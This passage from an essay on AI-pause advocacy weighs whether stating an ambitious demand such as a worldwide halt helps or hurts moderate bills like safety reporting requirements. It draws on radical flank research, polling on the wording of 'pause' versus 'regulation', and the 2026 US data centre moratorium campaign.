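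Since opinion can change so quickly, an advocate might decide to wait until a pause becomes popular with politicians and ask for it then. The danger is that governments may no longer be able to enforce one. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, identified fifteen developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and judged how hard each would be to reverse:

| Kind of development | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
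|---|---|---|---|
| Governments can't track or monitor chips | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Limits on training stop working | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Developers build or release dangerous models | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Politics turns against restraint | 3 | 2 | 0 |

When people call a pause infeasible, they usually have political obstacles in mind, and these are among the easiest to reverse. Companies can lose influence, and governments can change their minds about inspections. But if someone has trained a dangerous model, deleting it may not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that no copies remain. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it could take only a few, so inspectors would have to find far smaller groups of chips.

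Better algorithms would cause a similar problem for limits on training. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 advanced chips outside monitored sites. If progress continued at the slowest of those rates, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would fit on 16 in about eight years, or in a little over two at the fastest.

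Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, and his ratings are judgements rather than measurements. He also admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Waiting risks passing one, but it may also bring clearer evidence of danger that persuades governments to act. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that governments become willing to pause, and a 15% chance each year that they lose the ability if they haven't yet acted. The chance that they become willing in time is about 43%. Doubling the yearly chance of willingness would raise this to about 63%, but cutting the yearly chance of losing the ability to 5% would raise it to about 69%.

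These numbers are invented, but they show that an advocate can improve the odds of a pause without persuading anyone to support one. Barnett recommends that governments track chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor data centres and share information with rivals. He also wants companies to report their models' capabilities and any serious incidents. Our advocate's bill would carry out some of these recommendations. If the senator asks why someone who wants a worldwide halt is bringing a bill about safety reports, she can say that a government needs to know what the companies are building before it can decide whether to stop them.

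## Whether ambitious demands help or hurt moderate ones

When we compared our advocate's two campaigns, we assumed that stating her ideal would cut the chance of modest regulation from 40% to 35%. We could as easily have assumed a rise to 45%, because a reporting bill looks moderate beside a worldwide halt. Sociologists call it the radical flank effect when a movement's more radical members raise or lower support for its moderates. They have studied it for about forty years, mostly in campaigns for civil rights, animals and the climate.

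Ambitious demands can help moderates most simply through contrast. A senator who has just heard about a worldwide halt may find the reporting bill milder than he would have otherwise. Ambitious demands can also help through bargaining, but only if the senator first refuses the halt. When the advocate then retreats to the bill, he feels he should give something in return. Moderates lose through tarring, when listeners treat moderates and radicals as one group and dislike them all.

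An advocate who states an ideal without asking for it could still make moderate demands look more reasonable by contrast, or discredit them by association. She can't expect much from bargaining, because she hasn't made a large request that a senator could refuse before agreeing to a smaller one.

### Asking for too much first

In the classic experiment on bargaining, published in 1975, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked American students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week, unpaid, for at least two years. When the students refused, the researchers asked them to take some young offenders to the zoo for two hours instead. Twelve of 24 agreed, compared with four of 24 students who heard only the zoo request. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 400 people in a study published in 2021, and again found that refusing the large request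 made people more likely to grant the small one.

Cialdini's team also described both favours to another 24 students and asked whether they would do either. Six agreed to the zoo trip, which is too close to the four who agreed when asked only about the trip to show that hearing about the large favour helped. These students had heard about the large favour but had not turned it down, so they were in much the same position as a senator who hears about a halt that nobody is asking him to support. In a follow-up experiment, the large request also failed to help when a different person made the small one. Cialdini concluded that people were responding to a concession, which has to come from the person who made the first demand.

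To get this effect, our advocate would have to ask for the halt and then back down. Asking is honest if she wants the senator to act on the request, but if she asks only so that he will refuse, she is misleading him about what she expects. Unlike the students, who had to answer on the spot about one afternoon, the senator has weeks to think about the bill and has party leaders and donors to consider.

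Opening high can help in price negotiations too. In mock sales that Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler ran in 2001, the side that made the first offer tended to get the better price. But a buyer and a seller both want a deal and can settle on a price between their offers. The advocate has no vote to trade, and there is no obvious halfway point between a worldwide halt and a bill on safety reports.

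Representative Casar proposed a broad ban on superintelligence and called for a narrower one two months later, a sequence closer to the one in Cialdini's experiment. The next Congress hasn't yet had a chance to respond.

### Radical aims and radical tactics

Groups can be radical in their demands or in their tactics. A group that describes its ideal policy to a senator is radical only in its demands, so evidence about groups that block roads may not apply to it.

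Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, varied a group's demands and tactics separately. In their first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group that called either for better conditions on factory farms or for people to stop eating animals altogether. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails on meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

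The second experiment, with 1,656 people, did the same for the climate movement. Depending on the version, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either marched and taught or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

These were the average levels of support for the moderate group:

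| What people had read about the other group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical aims, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates by about a quarter of a point in the first experiment and almost four points in the second. Both effects are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked one person who had read about radical tactics and one who hadn't, the first would support the moderates more about 54% of the time. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, and people identified with them more. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

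Radical aims made no detectable difference to support for the moderates. Averaged over both kinds of tactics, they changed it by less than a tenth of a point in the first experiment and by about half a point in the second. The climate sample was large enough that a true loss of more than about two points out of 100 is unlikely. So the experiments give our advocate little reason to expect that someone else's call for a halt will either help her bill or do it much harm.

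The test of aims was weaker than the test of tactics, though. In the climate experiment, violence made people rate the group's tactics 46 points more radical, while the one-year deadline made them rate its aims only 26 points more radical. A more shocking aim might have had an effect in either direction. Simpson and his colleagues suspected that the public trusts actions more than statements of purpose because groups word those statements to make a good impression.

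In the animal rights experiment, the radical group's aim of ending all meat-eating cut support for the group itself from 4.46 to 2.53, twice the fall that its radical tactics caused. This matters for an advocate who puts both policies in one statement, because she is both the radical and the moderate. Another group's call for a halt may not make the senator less willing to support a reporting bill, but the senator may think less of the advocate if she calls for one herself. The experiment doesn't show how much less, because the group in it campaigned for its radical aim and offered no modest bill.

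An obvious solution is for one organisation to call for a halt and another to ask for the bill. Simpson and colleagues thought moderates might gain even more by openly distancing themselves from the radicals. But a moderate who privately wants a halt can't honestly call it unreasonable, though she can say that she is asking for something else.

The experiments may also overstate the effect of contrast. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, and nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were the same, as opponents of a bill would.

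Four later experiments tested radical tactics rather than ambitious demands, and their results are mixed on whether moderates gain. *The Radical Flank* reports two that used fake newspaper articles. Among 485 people in Britain who read about a campaign for sustainable university catering, a violent minority increased support for the moderates. Among 455 Americans who read about protests against fracking, a violent minority reduced support for the radicals. Anthropocene Magazine (2025) describes the other two, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which blockades and spray paint put people off the activists but didn't reduce support for the wider climate movement.

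### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The best evidence from a real campaign comes from Britain, where members of Just Stop Oil, a climate group, climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022 and stopped traffic for much of a week. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues compared the views of 1,415 people just before and just after the protests in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

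Social Change Lab, which ran the survey, reported in an earlier account that support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established and much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise was larger among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. But the survey had no control group, and a United Nations climate summit opened the day before the protests began.

A rough estimate from the published figures is that the protests contributed about a third of the rise in average support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, out of a total rise of 0.06. The summit may explain much of the rest.

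Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate *policies*. The association was slightly negative, though this could easily have been due to chance. There were also signs that people who already disliked environmental groups became more hostile. For an advocate who wants a bill passed, the finding on policy support matters more than the popularity of a moderate organisation.

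Just Stop Oil is also a poor model for someone who states an extreme ideal politely, because it used civil disobedience to press for something fairly moderate. Its main demand, an end to licences for new oil, gas and coal projects, was close to Labour Party policy. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports a July 2023 survey of 250 people, in which 83% had heard of the group but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

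Berglund and his colleagues did find a clear attempt to discredit Labour by linking it to the protesters. A Conservative minister, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", and the government used the group to justify granting more oil and gas licences. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed one, but by July opponents outnumbered supporters. Most of the change was among Conservative voters. Hardly anyone connected the protesters with licences, so Berglund's team thought these voters were following the government, which was also stressing independence from Russian energy. By February 2025 supporters of a ban outnumbered opponents again.

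Berglund and colleagues concluded that the group had been neither effective nor counterproductive in changing opinion on climate change or oil and gas, though it had helped make licences a political issue. The episode suggests that opponents can hurt a moderate party's reputation by linking it to radicals, even when it shares none of their tactics. It doesn't show that this does much lasting harm, since Labour won the next election.

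### The money that went to civil rights groups

The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term "radical flank effects" in 1984, in a study of who paid for the American civil rights movement. Many people believed that Black radicals had provoked a backlash among white Americans that harmed moderates. Haines reasoned that if so, outside donors should have given moderate groups less money as radicals became more prominent.

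According to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Morgan's (1990) review of Haines's later book, Haines followed the income of seven civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970. They ranged from the moderate National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, the most radical. Outside income for the moderates generally rose from 1957, while income for the two most radical groups fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had made donors more eager to support the moderates. He also pointed out that the major civil rights laws Congress passed in the 1960s met demands that moderates had made for years.

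Haines's data had large gaps. Morgan notes that Haines estimated or left blank 46% of the income figures, and that he omitted the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, even though their radicalism was part of his argument. Donations might have grown anyway as the movement won public sympathy. Causation could also run the other way, since a group losing support to moderates may turn to radical tactics to get noticed.

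The figures count against the idea that radicals always hurt moderates. They are weaker evidence about the effects of stating an ideal, because the radical groups differed from the moderates in both aims and tactics, and were pursuing their aims as hard as they could rather than only stating them.

### Calling it a pause or calling it regulation

Some people who favour strict limits on AI would rather not use the word "pause". In 2023 one writer suggested that they learn from opponents of housebuilding in England, who rarely say they are against houses. They ask that new houses be affordable and spare the countryside, and don't mind if these conditions prevent anything from being built. AI campaigners could likewise demand safety audits, ethics reviews and proof of safety. Critics replied that campaigners against genetically modified crops and nuclear power had been successful while openly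 opposing those technologies.

The polling gives this advice some support. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities found that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose one. When it asked whether the government should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, 70% said yes and 21% said no.

The 19-point gap exaggerates the difference, because another 20% were neutral about a pause, while the regulation results include no neutral group. Among people who took a side, 67% supported a pause and 77% supported regulation. Changing the wording of the pause question makes almost as much difference. The polling company YouGov asked about a pause in several ways and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against, so 72% to 76% of those who took a side supported a pause.

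So "regulation" is the more popular word, but "pause" is not deeply unpopular. Neither poll measured how people respond when they hear about both. Researchers could test this by describing the reporting bill to two groups, telling only one of them that the bill's author would prefer a worldwide halt, and then asking both about the bill. They would need about 1,500 people in each group to reliably detect a five-point difference.

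The housing strategy can also be dishonest. An advocate can honestly ask for proof of safety if she thinks companies should have to provide it. But if she chose the test because she expects nobody to pass it for decades, and lets the senator think it is a formality, she is hiding that she wants the regulation to act as a halt. Christiano avoided this by saying openly that very good scaling policies might lead to a long pause.

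### The data centre moratorium

The bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 is a real example of an ambitious demand. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, it would immediately halt construction of AI data centres until national safeguards were in place to ensure that AI was safe, that workers shared in the gains and that data centres didn't raise electricity prices or harm the environment.

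The moratorium had started as a fringe idea. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, first called for one in October 2025, and its policy director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed it "out of hand". Moderates also dismissed the bill. Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026) reports that Senator Warner made the remark at a conference on the day of the announcement. Senator Fetterman called a moratorium "China First" and said America could put "appropriate guardrails" in place, according to Fox News. Leicht, writing the following week, expected other moderates to condemn the idea too.

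Milder measures then began to do better. In August Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, signed an order restricting data centres. Fetterman objected to it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fetterman rejects data center and AI 'doomsdaying' after Shapiro executive order*. In September the House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by a wide margin, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). The bill would press states to make technology companies pay for the new power infrastructure their data centres need.

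The day after the House passed the bill, Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, blocked a request to pass it quickly in the Senate. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal took the opportunity to promote their own bill on electricity costs, as Portuondo, Davidson and Acharya (2026) report in *Senate roadblock sparks new competition over data center bills*. Senate Democrats blocked the House bill again on 30 September because they thought it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026).

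People who discuss contrast tend to leave out the risk that an ambitious demand, while making a bill look mild to its opponents, can also make it look too weak to its supporters. Heinrich had his own alternative, so he might have objected even if nobody had proposed a moratorium. But our advocate could cause the same problem in her meeting. If she convinces the senator that only a worldwide halt would be safe, he may wonder why he should bother with safety reports.

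Meanwhile, the moratorium itself gained support. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and two weeks later Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, and several colleagues called for a moratorium outside the Capitol, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Food & Water Watch also counts Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the committee that handles energy, among its supporters. Since March, the idea has moved beyond the fringe among House Democrats. It still needs votes from Senate moderates and a signature from a president who promotes data centres.

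It is hard to tell whether the ambitious bill helped the milder ones. More than 100 communities had passed their own moratoriums before it appeared, and by October 71% of Americans opposed building data centres, as Cohen (2026) notes in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*. Anger about electricity costs could have produced the moratorium, the governor's order and the House bill independently. Still, moderate politicians condemned the radical proposal in the spring, and milder measures on the same subject advanced by the autumn, which would be surprising if radical proposals strongly discredited moderate ones.

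The campaign's aims are less encouraging for people who fear human extinction from AI. At the November event Chellie Pingree, a congresswoman from Maine, complained that data centres strained the power grid and polluted the air and water. The milder Senate bills dealt with who pays for electricity, so a senator could support all of them without having a view on whether AI might escape human control.

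### Shifting the Overton window

Leicht had predicted something like this. He argued that a radical flank helps only when moderates want the same thing and propose milder ways of getting it. Nobody was proposing a milder version of the pause. Warner and Fetterman rejected the idea entirely, and a recent AI proposal from another moderate Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, seemed to him to address entirely different problems. He expected any moderate who borrowed from the campaign to repeat its popular warnings about jobs and leave out its warnings about catastrophe.

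He also thought a diluted version of the demand had to be worth having. A climate activist who demands an end to fossil fuels can welcome almost any law that cuts emissions, but a diluted AI pause might be worse than no pause.

Leicht's description of the moderates was fair in March 2026 but is less fair now. Since September, the heads of the largest AI companies have backed slower development, and Amodei has proposed laws to enforce it while rejecting a halt. Amodei shares the campaigners' fear of catastrophe but wants milder measures, which is the relationship Leicht said was missing. If senators find a moderate plan more acceptable when they compare it with a more ambitious one, Amodei's plan could now benefit. Leicht's point about dilution also applies mainly to weaker *pauses*. Reporting requirements are also milder than a halt, and Leicht supports that kind of rule.

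Leicht conceded that moderate ideas need more extreme ones beside them, and that Congress had mostly been choosing between mild safety rules and no rules. He would have found the strategy more convincing if the radical proposal had been sounder, less prominent and further from the political fringe. A careful statement that a verified worldwide halt would be safest fits that description better than a proposed ban on building data centres in one country.

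Supporters of public demands for a pause often reply that such demands make it easier for politicians to discuss AI's dangers, even if no one adopts them. They point to 2023, when the letter calling for a six-month pause appeared in March. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety.

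The letters probably helped, but OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, eight days before the March letter, and politicians would have paid more attention to AI that year anyway. It is also hard to tell how much the demand for a pause contributed. The May statement, which named a danger but didn't ask for any policy, attracted more support from the people building AI than the March letter did.

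A commenter in the 2023 discussion of housebuilding made the same argument about Extinction Rebellion, a British protest group that demanded net-zero carbon emissions by 2025. The commenter thought this extreme date had brought the government's 2050 target into the mainstream. Parliament did adopt the 2050 target in June 2019, two months after the group's largest protests. But in October 2018, before Extinction Rebellion formally launched, ministers had already asked their official advisers to consider a net-zero target, so the protests may have sped up the decision but didn't start the process.

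The clearest trace of the 2023 letter is in the moratorium campaign. Sanders's office cited it three years later as a precedent, along with more recent remarks by company leaders. The office noted that Demis Hassabis had said he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and that Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. It reported these conditions accurately, but used the remarks to promote a bill that would stop construction in the United States without waiting for anyone else.
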